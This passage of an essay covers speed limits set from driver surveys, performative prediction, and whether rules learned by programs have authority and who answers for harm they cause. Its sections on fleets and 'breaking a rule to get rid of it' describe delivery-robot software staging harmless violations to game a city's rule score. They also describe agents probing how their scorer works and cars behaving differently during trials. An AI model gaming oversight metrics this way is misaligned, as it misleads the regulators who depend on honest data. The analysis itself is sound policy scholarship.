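These results don't necessarily conflict. Utah changed the limit on long, fast interstates, where the road does little to slow drivers, whereas most of the 1997 sites were short stretches of two-lane road and the main analysis excluded freeways. A National Academies review of the wider research found that speeds usually rise when limits do, but by only a fraction of the increase. A small rise can still matter. A 2019 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which McMurray cites, linked each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit to an 8.5% higher risk of death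 on interstates and a 2.8% higher risk on other roads.

### The federal manual changes course

The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets national standards for American road signs. Until recently, it advised engineers to post limits in speed zones within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. According to the National Academies, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Federal Highway Administration in 2017 to remove this advice. The board also wanted the manual to require engineers to consider factors it had listed as optional, such as crashes and pedestrian activity.

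The Federal Highway Administration (2023) narrowed this advice in a new edition that took effect in January 2024. On main roads through towns and suburbs, it now tells engineers not to use the 85th percentile without considering the road's surroundings, design, crash record and several other factors. On freeways and rural highways, the limit should still be within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed if the other factors give no reason to depart from it and the agency setting the limit has considered ways to slow traffic.

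The new edition also addresses the feedback problem. Engineers should look at past surveys, and if the 85th-percentile speed has kept rising in a place that doesn't suit a higher limit, they should consider redesigning the road or enforcing the existing limit. Under the old approach, a rising speed was a reason to raise the limit. A December 2025 revision did not change this guidance. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*, the only edits to the section on speed limit signs corrected a misspelling of "percentile" and the title of a reference book.

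In January 2025, the agency published non-binding guidance on how to carry out the new kind of study. The *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025) treats the speed survey as one of six factors and as a description of how people currently drive. It also explains target speed, the highest speed at which an agency wants people to drive, given what is beside the road and who uses it. A sample table suggests 50 mph or more for a main road in open country, and 25 mph or less for one in a city centre. The target speed serves as an objective, and it can't be derived from a survey of drivers.

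The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), the professional body for traffic engineers, now takes much the same view. In an old brochure, it said drivers could "vote with their feet" by stepping on the accelerator. But ITE's *Setting Speed Limits* now advises engineers to review the road before considering a higher limit when drivers exceed the target speed.

Some states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule faster than others. SSTI's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule to set speeds* (2025) describes a growing number of efforts to allow lower limits, including in Ohio, where cities can now base limits on the median driver's speed on streets with many pedestrians and cyclists. In Texas, however, TxDOT's *Regulatory Speed Signs (R2 Series)* still ties posted limits to the 85th percentile.

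Basing the limit on the median driver's speed would weaken the feedback but might not end it. At the sites in the 1997 study, the average limit was at about the 45th percentile of drivers' speeds, so the median driver was slightly over the limit.

### A small model of the feedback

A simple invented model shows when the cycle stops. Suppose engineers survey a road every few years and post exactly the speed they measure. That speed depends partly on the road and partly on the current sign:

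next limit = (1 − a) × N + a × (L + m)

N is the speed drivers would choose if there were no limit, L is the current limit, and m is the amount by which drivers usually exceed a limit. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the limit affects their speed. They drive at N if a is 0 and at L plus m if a is 1.

Let N be 45 mph, m be 5 mph and the first limit be 35 mph. If a is 0.5, drivers go halfway between 45 and 40 (the limit plus m), so the first survey sets the new limit at 42.5. The next two surveys raise it to 46.25 and about 48.1, and it eventually settles at 50.

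| Responsiveness (a) | Limit after one survey | Limit after three surveys | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 46.2 | 46.25 |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 48.1 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 49.6 | 65 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | never; it rises by 5 each time |

As long as a is below 1, the limit settles at N + am ÷ (1 − a). Drivers who pay more attention to signs therefore end up with a higher limit. After one survey, though, they look like the best-behaved drivers in the table, so an official who checked only once would rank the roads in the reverse of their final order.

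The studies suggest very different values of a. In Utah, raising the limit by 5 mph raised speeds by 3.1 mph, so a was roughly 0.6. At the 1997 sites where agencies moved the limit by 15 mph or more, speeds changed by less than 1.5 mph, so a was at most about 0.1. With N and m as above, the limit would settle at 52.5 mph in the first case and 45.6 mph in the second. The ratchet that critics describe could therefore occur on some roads even if drivers on others are indifferent to the limit, as Beeber argues.

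The model overestimates how high the limit would climb. Real drivers would probably stop adding 5 mph once the limit felt too fast for the road, and agencies can't post limits above the maximum in state law. But even if drivers ignore the sign completely, the limit ends up at whatever speed they like, and pedestrians have no influence on that speed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

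Machine-learning researchers call the same problem "performative prediction", after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A limit based on a speed survey works like a prediction of how fast people will drive, and posting it changes how fast they drive.

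Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two things that a program might aim for. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model would do better once people had reacted to it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss is the penalty the program minimises. Its curvature as the model changes is at least γ, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β. If the loss is half the squared gap between the limit and the measured speed, γ and β are both 1 and ε is a. The condition then becomes a < 1, which is when the limits in the table settle.

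In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed that a stable model can be far from optimal, and identified conditions under which a program can search directly for the optimal one. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj (2022) extended the theory to populations whose reaction depends on both their current state and the new model, as with drivers who take months to get used to a sign.

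A speed limit can be stable without being optimal. Suppose a program scores each possible limit on its distance from the speed people drive and on the harm that speed causes. When it retrains on last year's survey, the recorded speeds are fixed, so the harm is the same for every limit and the program picks the surveyed speed. With a at 0.5, it still settles at 50. A program that allowed for drivers' reactions would choose a lower limit, because that would slow some of them down. DDNR's revised norms also did worse on unregulated traffic, since the program had learned from drivers who were reacting to the old norms.

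Now suppose residents and drivers discuss the road and agree that people should travel at 40 mph. To get that speed with signs alone, the city would have to post 30. The next survey would measure 40 and recommend posting 40, and the one after that would recommend 45. Following the surveys would therefore raise the limit that produces the agreed speed, but would leave in place a limit of 50, which produces a speed nobody agreed to.

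But if the city posted 30, most drivers would break the limit every day. The city might do better to narrow the lanes. If that reduced N from 45 to 35, the surveys themselves would settle at 40. The 2023 manual recommends this kind of change, which also addresses Beeber's complaint about roads that encourage people to drive above the posted limit.

### Fleets in the survey

The 85th-percentile rule assumes that drivers act separately and that each has only a tiny influence on the limit. Software could change that, even if nobody intended it.

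If every car drove at exactly the posted speed, a would be 1 and m would be 0 in the model, so the next limit would always equal the current one. A survey would confirm any limit, whether it was 20 mph or 80. If an engineer at the cars' manufacturer instead changed one software setting to let them go 5 mph over, the limit would rise by 5 mph after every survey.

If a speed limit is set at the 85th-percentile speed, a single developer whose cars are the fastest on the road can determine it with just over 15% of the traffic. Suppose 1,000 cars use a road, and 160 of them run identical software and travel at 47 mph, faster than all the others. The 850th car, counting from the slowest, is one of those 160, so the 85th-percentile speed is 47 mph whatever lower speeds the other 840 drivers choose.

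A cautious developer has much less power. If 500 of every 1,000 cars ran software that drove very slowly, the 850th car would be the 350th of the 500 others, so the rule would use those drivers' 70th percentile instead of their 85th. To set the limit by itself, the slow fleet would need 85% of the traffic. Using the median would remove this asymmetry, because a slow or fast fleet would then need about half the traffic. The choice of percentile therefore determines how large a group must be to set the limit regardless of how everyone else drives.

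The copies also add much less information than the same number of independent choices would. If 160 cars drive at 47 mph because of one line of code, the data contain one judgment counted 160 times, as when Condorcet's drivers all copied the first.

### Breaking a rule to get rid of it

A developer might also break a rule on purpose to change the data. Suppose a city uses Morales's necessity score and drops any rule that scores below 0.2. Its stop rule for delivery robots has 40 recorded violations, 10 of which led to a conflict, so it scores 0.25. One company then has its robots skip the stop 11 times at empty crossings at 3 a.m. None of these violations leads to a conflict, so the score falls to 10 ÷ 51, or about 0.196, and the city drops the rule for every robot at every hour.

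The company would pay 11 fines once and save a few seconds at every crossing from then on. A fleet as busy as Starship's makes about 87 crossings a minute, so it could commit the violations very quickly. They would look like ordinary carelessness in the log, and the company would rely on nobody noticing that they were deliberate. A protester, by contrast, tells the people who review the rule what the protest is about.

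Nobody has to plan this. If a company trained its software to minimise delivery times over many rounds of rule changes, the software could in principle learn that harmless violations tend to be followed by looser rules. Many of the July agents put a great deal of effort into finding out how their scorer worked. If a city published its formula so that residents could check it, such agents could simply read it.

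Research on ordinary machine learning suggests that a small number of participants can be enough. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues studied groups whose members agree to alter their own data in the same way. When they trained language models on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, groups that made up a very small fraction of the data could exert significant control over what a model learned. Freelancers would have to find and persuade one another before acting together, while a company can give its whole fleet the same instruction in an update.

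### Evidence from outside the loop

The oldest remedy, which Hammond and Kreml wanted, is to check the limit against something other than drivers' speeds. A city could use hospital records or counts of pedestrians crossing. A developer can stage a harmless violation much more easily than it can change the number of injuries treated at the local hospital.

Outside measures have gaps too. The National Transportation Safety Board found that police record speeding inconsistently after crashes, which makes it look less common than it is. Schroeder and colleagues warn that crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists often go unreported, and that fast traffic can discourage people from walking along a road or crossing it. If everyone at the assisted living community on Mitchaw Road stopped walking to the park, the crash record would improve. Schroeder and colleagues suggest using video to count near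 misses, which are much more common than crashes, but this would also miss people who avoid the road.

A city could limit the influence of copies of the same driving software by counting each developer once or capping any developer's share of the data. This would stop a large fleet from dominating the sample by size alone. But if every developer counted equally, a start-up with three cars on quiet roads would have as much influence as a firm with records from millions of junctions. A company could also get around the limits by splitting its fleet among subsidiaries or making trivial changes to the software in each group of cars. Two rival firms might license the same driving model, so that counting each firm once would count the same judgment twice. To detect this, officials would need to examine how the cars make decisions, which a traffic log doesn't reveal.

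The most direct remedy is to assign different limits to similar roads at random. A city could then measure how drivers react and estimate a, instead of mistaking their reaction for an independent opinion about the road. The 1997 study's researchers wanted to do this, but states and local agencies refused to let them choose roads at random because of legal requirements, the risk of lawsuits and concern about public confidence. The researchers had to use places where agencies already planned to change the limit, sometimes because of a bad run of crashes. Crashes often fall after a bad run anyway, which makes the effect of a new limit harder to isolate. This is one reason the Federal Highway Administration cautions against applying the findings to other roads.

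Software makes random assignment easier, since a city could send each robot fleet a different waiting time for each district every week. But rules in one place can affect behaviour in another. In Utah, cars sped up by 3.1 mph where the speed limit rose and by 2.6 mph on nearby roads. A trial that used the nearby roads for comparison would have put the effect at only 0.5 mph. Developers would also have a reason to behave differently during a trial. A company that wants a higher limit and knows when the trial ends could have its cars take extra care on the faster roads until then.

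## Could a rule that nobody decided on have authority?

Suppose a city overcomes these problems and its program starts producing crossing rules that reduce injuries without causing long delays. No council member has read the rules and no engineer chose them. The city can fine a robot operator who breaks one, but fear of a fine is a reason to obey anyone who can collect it, including a gangster. Does the operator also have a duty to follow the rule because the program produced it?

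The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority from normative authority. A government has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule. It has normative authority only if its directives can actually create duties. If such a government sets a speed limit of 55 mph, drivers have a duty to obey it, and most theorists think this duty comes from who set the limit, regardless of the merits of the number.

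A program could acquire de facto authority just by working well for a few years. Philosophers disagree about whether normative authority also depends on good results or instead requires a proper procedure.

### A program that knows the road better

The theory most favourable to learned norms comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who defended even democracy mainly by its results. He called it the service conception and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority*. Under its central condition, which Kirby (2017) sets out in *The Service Conception*, someone has authority over you only if you would act better on the reasons you already have by trying to follow their directives than by not trying.

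Suppose a driver judges correctly whether to enter a busy junction 90% of the time, and a rule learned from millions of crossings is right 97% of the time. Over 1,000 junctions, she would make 100 mistakes by herself and 30 by following the rule. If she follows the rule only when she agrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and still makes 100 mistakes. To benefit, she has to let the rule replace her own judgment, which Raz thought was part of accepting an authority.

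This condition doesn't mention a human author, and *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's account to AI in government. But the condition has to hold for each person separately. Raz thought that a leading pharmacologist might have no duty to defer to the government about which drugs are safe. By the same reasoning, a learned norm could have authority over a new driver but not over someone who judges road conditions better than the program does. Raz accepted that political authorities probably have less authority than they claim. This problem affects traffic rules less than most rules, because even an excellent driver has reason to do what other drivers expect.

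To count towards Raz's test, the 97% accuracy score also has to reflect the driver's reasons, but a program like DDNR is scored on labels that somebody else supplied. A lorry driver has reasons to get home, to avoid hitting anyone and to spare the people beside the road from fumes. Some of these are duties to other people, so a rule can serve the driver's reasons by slowing the lorry down. If the labels leave out one of these reasons, the accuracy score can't reveal it.

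Kirby describes a further condition, that an authority's directives must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. DDNR looks for the rule that best fits the labels, without weighing those reasons. It could meet this condition only if we counted the work of the people who chose the labels, and then those people would look more like the authority than the program.

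### Where deciding for yourself matters more

Raz excluded some matters from authority. He held that people are "part creators of their own moral world", so it is sometimes more important for them to decide for themselves than to decide well. Even if a program could use records of which couples stay together to pick spouses more successfully than people do, a rule about whom to marry would have no authority over them.

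Most traffic rules are far from this limit, but some rules about conduct in the street are closer. Accident records might support a rule that no child under 11 may walk to school alone. A parent who thinks her nine-year-old is ready could reply that making such decisions is part of bringing up a child, even if she judges risk slightly less well than the program does.

Raz also held that people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they can't act better by relying on it. Published injury figures could help people judge this for a learned norm. But if the program changes its rules every week, the figures will mostly describe rules that are no longer in force, and drivers will have to trust the program rather than any particular rule. Placani criticises Raz's theory over this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.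 Human governments may have trouble meeting it too.

### Whose view is it?

Leiter Reports' *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010) explains that, for Raz, an authoritative directive must express someone's view about what people ought to do. This requirement is a direct problem for rules that nobody decided on, because a program can propose a crossing rule without having any such view, just by finding a condition that separates the good traces from the bad ones.

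The council could reply that it has a view, namely that robots ought to follow whatever rules the program produces. A law student once made a similar point about moral principles that courts treat as law: the officials who apply them have a view about what counts as law. The answer in Leiter Reports is that the particular norms may still express nobody's view of what people should do. Likewise, nobody has decided that robots should wait four seconds outside the school, even though the council has decided that the program sets the waiting times.

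In *What is the problem with authority*, Owens argues that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes to whoever gave it. If nobody decided on a rule, there may be no one to take on that responsibility.

Some legal philosophers think law can do without an author's intention. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that language models support this view, because the models have no intentions but produce legal text that people can interpret and apply. The paper begins with a case from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the 35-member city council adopted an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed in 2023 that he had generated it with a 49-word prompt.

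The ordinance shows that a law doesn't need a human drafter, but not that it can exist without anyone deciding on it, because the councillors meant to adopt the text in front of them. Rabanos and Spaić point out that we establish what a large assembly intended by checking whether it followed its procedure, not by finding out what each member intended. A council that voted on each learned norm would pass that check, but if the program's norms took effect automatically, there would be no vote to check.

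Custom is a better precedent, because it can bind people although no legislator ever adopted it. But the people who live under a custom also make it, by keeping it and criticising those who don't, and they can gradually abandon it. This takes time, whereas software can introduce a rule immediately. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, calls it a "normative shortcut" when designers build the behaviour they want straight into code, without waiting for a practice to form or leaving users room to interpret it. A learned norm is less of a shortcut if it comes from people's own conduct and they can still break it, but if it appears overnight, it isn't yet a custom.

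### Why knowing better isn't enough

The philosopher David Estlund agrees that some people know more than others about how to govern, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowing more to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. Your doctor may be right that you should eat less, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Himma makes a similar objection to Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

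Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, lays out the argument that worries Estlund:

1. We should judge procedures for making public decisions partly by outcomes that are good or bad whatever the procedure.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate if those people hold most of the power.
4. So decisions are more likely to be legitimate if an elite makes them.

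If we replace "some people" with "some program", this becomes an argument for learned norms. Estlund rejects the third step. He thinks a justification for power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave graduates extra votes, for example, others could object that graduates might share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. People could have the same doubt about whoever chose a program's data and objective.

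Supporters of learned norms can reply that a program doesn't rank citizens. Giving graduates extra votes implies that everyone else's judgment counts for less, but setting one waiting time for all robots insults nobody. Sceptics can also check a program's record. This reply works fairly well for waiting times, because nearly everyone wants fewer injuries and can count them. It doesn't work for the choice between fewer injuries and faster deliveries, because no record can show who weighs the two correctly.

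Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to decide better than chance would, much as we respect a jury's verdict partly because trials tend to find the truth. So a council that decided no better than a coin toss couldn't use his argument against a program.

### Predicting an agreement

Habermas sets a more demanding standard. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse, roughly a discussion that is open to anyone and decided only by the better argument.

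Habermas thinks people need real discussion to test what they take their interests to be, even though the word "could" seems to leave room for a program that instead predicts from surveys and records which rule they would agree on. The Texas deliberative polls support him on this point, since many participants changed their minds about paying more for renewable energy. A program that had only their earlier answers would have predicted the wrong agreement.

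A program trained on records from enough such polls might also learn to predict how participants change their minds. But its prediction that people would agree wouldn't be an agreement, just as a friend's correct prediction that two people would agree to marry doesn't make them married.

Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, makes a related objection. In a democracy, he argues, citizens should be able both to make the law and to be subject to it, giving reasons in the first role and demanding them in the second. A program that makes rules from records of behaviour treats citizens as "streams of behavioral data". Those records can show that a pedestrian waited 40 seconds at the kerb, but they don't include her argument that she shouldn't have had to wait.

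Günther also worries about rules tailored to each person. If every driver has a different speed limit, no driver knows what the law requires of the others, so drivers can hardly object to it together. A city could avoid this by publishing one rule for everyone.

Defenders of learned norms can point out that most citizens aren't authors of ordinary law in any strong sense, since they vote every few years and never speak at a hearing. But citizens can still join a campaign to repeal a law, and the legislators they need to persuade can listen to them. A city with learned norms could preserve some of this by letting residents force a public debate on any rule the program makes.

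### Reasons that people can't follow

Danaher worries mainly that people may lose track of how the rules come about. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People used to put books with books, so anyone could find one. Under Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, a program assigns each item to any shelf with space, and workers need the program to plan a route to it. They know the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of where everything is. Danaher fears that lawmaking could gradually become like this. But he doesn't want to sabotage such systems, because they bring benefits, such as finding tax evaders an understaffed agency would miss.

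Danaher thinks people must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, and that knowing its general purpose isn't enough. He doesn't expect everyone to understand every detail. Few people understand ordinary legislation either, and hardly any driver could explain the rules on exhaust emissions, let alone the reasons for them. Most people never examine the factors behind a statute, but a journalist or an opposition politician can, whereas even the designers of some machine-learning systems can't do this for their systems' decisions.

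Many learned norms are easier to understand and check than the systems Danaher has in mind. DDNR produces a short rule that any driver can read, and another team could rerun the calculation that selected it. But this might not satisfy a driver who asks why the limit starts at the second kilometre, because the only answer may be that it fitted the data. A language model, by contrast, can generate a fluent reason for each of its rules, whether or not it is the real one.

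Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's obligations to the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different argument. But a city that runs an algorithm still has obligations to its residents, and it can breach them by using one that nobody can examine. Volkov's reply would be good only if no person or institution ran the algorithm.

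In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that the people who govern by algorithm have the duty to explain. They owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, but may give them only to its representatives if publishing the details would let people cheat the system. They should be able to show which rules and data the system used, whether a small change in the data would have produced a different result, and who authorised it.

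Lazar uses Robodebt to show what explanations can reveal. This Australian system sent thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits, based on averages of people's income. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income looks like $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have had wages while she was claiming. Once a lawsuit revealed the rule, people could see that the system should never have applied it.

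Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that doctors can test drugs in trials and usually want what their patients want, neither of which is generally true of people who govern by algorithm. He adds that a ruler can be wise and kind and still be a dictator.

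The medical comparison is partly persuasive for crossing rules, because a city can test them in trials. If a good trial showed that a rule halved injuries, residents could reasonably accept a limited explanation of why it worked. They would still need someone to explain why the city counted injuries but not the walks people gave up.

### Using AI to make the law on AI

Günther observes that a steam engine can't decide who pays when a steam engine explodes, but AI could help to regulate AI. He sees an infinite regress in this. If legislatures rely on AI to write and enforce the law, the law on the responsible use of AI will also depend on AI, and that use of AI will need regulating in turn, again with the help of AI.

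Human lawmakers are in a similar position, since people also write the constitutions that restrain them. And the regress stops once people write one layer of rules without AI. A council could list on a single page what the program may never change, like the 28-degree limit in Ghoroghi's building.

The difficulty is more practical than logical. The councillors have to know what the program is doing before they can decide what that page should contain. If it has made thousands of rules, they will probably ask another program for a summary. If both programs run on the same language model, the summary may miss the same things the rules do. The councillors would therefore need some evidence that hasn't passed through AI, such as what they see by standing at a crossing for an hour.

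### Approval in advance

An elected council could answer many of these objections by approving the program before it starts. Legislatures already delegate many decisions, such as where to allow parking.

This fits Lazar's view that people may exercise power over others only if those others have authorised them, usually through democratic institutions. He holds that authorisation, like consent, should be informed and public, and that people must be able to withdraw it. In one of his examples, a town secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to act as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, neither of you can show that the order is genuine, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Residents would likewise need a way to check that a new crossing rule came from the program the council approved.

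The request for approval also has to come from someone entitled to make it. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a variation by Lea Brilmayer in which a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, and the board's silence does not count as agreement. A robot company that posts its own crossing rules online and receives no complaints is in much the same position as the window washer.

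Approval of a set of rules weakens as the rules change. In another invented example, a council reviews 200 rules and authorises a program to improve them. Each week the program replaces 2% of the rules, picked at random from those in force. About 70 of the original rules remain after a year, and about nine remain after three years. Each change may have been small and sensible, but the councillors have now read hardly any of the rules in force.

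If the council approved the 200 rules themselves, its approval covers few of the rules now in force. If it approved a method for reaching a stated objective, replacing the rules may not by itself end the program's authority, just as a parliament doesn't lose its authority by replacing old laws. But voters can remove a parliament whose laws they have come to dislike, and they need a comparable way to remove a program.

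Rules can also change in practice when the body that applies them has a different objective from the body that made them. Governments have largely left the enforcement of online copyright to the big platforms, which avoid liability if they promptly remove pirated material. The easiest way for them to do this is to remove some lawful material too. Lazar argues that the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do, even though no legislature has changed it.

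So a council's approval should probably lapse after a year or two unless the council reviews the current rules and renews it. The council also has to be able to withdraw its approval in practice. If the city has dismissed everyone who knew how to write a crossing rule, the council may be unable to use its legal power to switch the program off.

### How the verdict changes with the handover

Most of these objections are much weaker when data only inform people, or when a program proposes rules and people decide on them. Each rule then expresses the council's view, and the program's output serves as expert advice. But the council may still approve rules without properly considering them. If it receives 60 proposals for a three-hour meeting, it has three minutes for each. The vote would be procedurally valid, but it would hardly meet Habermas's standard for deliberation or Lazar's demand that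 authorisation be informed.

When a program adjusts a rule within limits, the rule's authority depends on how wide those limits are. If a council has debated the matter and would accept any wait between two and six seconds, it has made the important decision and has good reason to let a program with better information pick the number. A range from zero to 60 seconds would leave nearly the whole decision to the program.

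If the program decides alone, it could pass Raz's test of results in a narrow field where it has a good record. It would fail his requirement that each directive express someone's view, unless the council's general instruction counts as such a view. Estlund and Habermas would object unless people could reasonably accept both the arrangement and its objective, and Lazar would also require authorisation that people can still withdraw. Günther says that tailored rules are "not a question of either/or, but of degree or scope", as long as people remain responsible for judging what the law should be and how to follow it.

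### Rules that bind only machines

A rule may need less justification if no human has to obey it, but a crossing rule for delivery robots still gives their operators a duty to make the robots comply. The city therefore owes the operators a justification. Himma (2024) argues in *The Nature of Authority* that only rational, personal beings can issue authoritative directives or be subject to them. If today's delivery robots aren't such beings, the rule works like an engineering specification for them rather than an authoritative directive, and the city doesn't owe them a justification.

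Some rules, like the July agents' HOLD label, affect almost nobody outside the system. If a program changed such a label every hour, no person would have to do anything differently, and the new label would only need to work.

But a rule that binds only machines can affect many people, as the pricing algorithms' norm would in a real market. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you, and people can be subject to it without being given orders. A pedestrian has no duties under a rule about when robots may enter the road, but a robot may hit her. Even though the city doesn't have to show that she must obey the rule, it has to justify the risk to her, as it would if human couriers were pushing the carts.

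### What people would accept

Public acceptance is different from legitimacy, although Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, show that writers on automated decisions often confuse the two. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that "legitimacy" covers both what people accept and what they ought to accept, and recommends distinguishing the two meanings.

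There is little evidence on whether people would accept machine-generated rules. In Porto Alegre, Rosário didn't disclose that he had used ChatGPT for a proposal because he was sure the council wouldn't even have voted on it otherwise, but this was only one politician's guess about his colleagues.

Surveys that asked more directly are several years old. For *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. In Spain, 66% were in favour, while in the United Kingdom 69% were against. The question combined two proposals, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians might have said yes.

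An experiment gave a less favourable result. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, had 572 people assess decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by politicians alone for both process and results, but tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. This suggests that people, like the philosophers, care how much decision-making is handed to AI. But both studies came before ChatGPT, and neither asked about rules learned from records of conduct, so they are weak evidence of what people would think of such rules now.

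Even a recent survey with a clear result couldn't show that a program had rightful authority, just as drivers can't accept rolling stops on behalf of pedestrians. Kirby notes that Raz gave consent and respect only a small role, where they might give authority to a government that almost qualified without them. Acceptance matters more for whether a rule works. If drivers distrust a program and ignore its rule about who goes first at a junction, the rule won't prevent many collisions, however good the data behind it.

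## Who answers for a learned norm, and how can someone be kept answerable?

Even a rule that most people accept can lead to an injury, and the injured person will want to know who is responsible. In a hypothetical case, a city lets a program revise its stop rule for delivery robots every week. From 90 days of records, the program learns that stopping does little good where few people cross, so it lets robots roll through any crossing used by fewer than five pedestrians an hour. One of these crossings is outside a church hall that was closed for repairs during those 90 days. On the first Thursday after the hall reopens, a 74-year-old woman leaves a lunch club there and steps into the road from behind a parked van. A robot rolls through without stopping, knocks her down and breaks her hip.

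At least five parties had a part in this:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Company that collected the data | where it counted pedestrians, and for how long | that 90 days might not be typical |
| Official who chose the objective | which harms count and how much risk is acceptable | roughly how many people the rule would injure |
| Developer of the program | how much data it used and which rules it could write | that some crossings would get busier later |
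| Robot operator | whether its robots stopped anyway | that this crossing was busy, once its robots' cameras recorded the crowd |
| Agency that approved the rule | whether the rule took effect | that the hall would reopen, because the city had approved the repairs |

The rule allowed robots to roll through but didn't require them to, so the operator could have kept them stopping, even if it says it only followed the rule. A different office did handle the building permit, as the agency could point out, but somebody at the city either decided not to have the two offices check with each other or never thought about it.

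The official had told the program to accept up to one injury per million crossings. If the city's robots make 40,000 crossings a day without stopping, that limit allows one injury every 25 days, or about 15 a year. The official could have worked this out beforehand, even though nobody could have predicted this particular accident.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who had control. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

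A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so no manual can specify what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

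One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each result. A company that knowingly sells brakes that fail once in 10,000 journeys is responsible for the crashes, even though it can't predict which drivers will crash. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. It is central to learned norms, because whoever sets the objective and the thresholds chooses a level of risk for thousands of cases at once.

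The reply is also stronger for learned norms than for robot pets. A rule about crossings with fewer than five pedestrians an hour is short enough to read before it takes effect, and a reader could have asked how old the pedestrian counts were. Nobody can read the weights of a robot pet's neural network and tell that the pet has learned to gallop.

This doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose the official had set a strict limit, the developer had tested the rule in other districts, and the hall had opened without telling anyone. Then there might be nobody to blame, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that society bears the cost of such accidents, for example through insurance. All five parties might also have been slightly careless, but none careless enough to deserve serious blame.

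Someone can owe an explanation even when nobody deserves blame. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, use the example of a lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion but rejects creditworthy black applicants. A regulator can call the lender to account, investigate and find no negligence. The lender is accountable throughout because it has to answer to the regulator, but it isn't blameworthy.

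Chopra and Singh also warn against substituting a penalty for an answer. If a nurse who gives a drug without a prescription only loses a bonus, the rule has become "obey or pay". A city that fined the robot operator and closed the case would never learn about the church hall.

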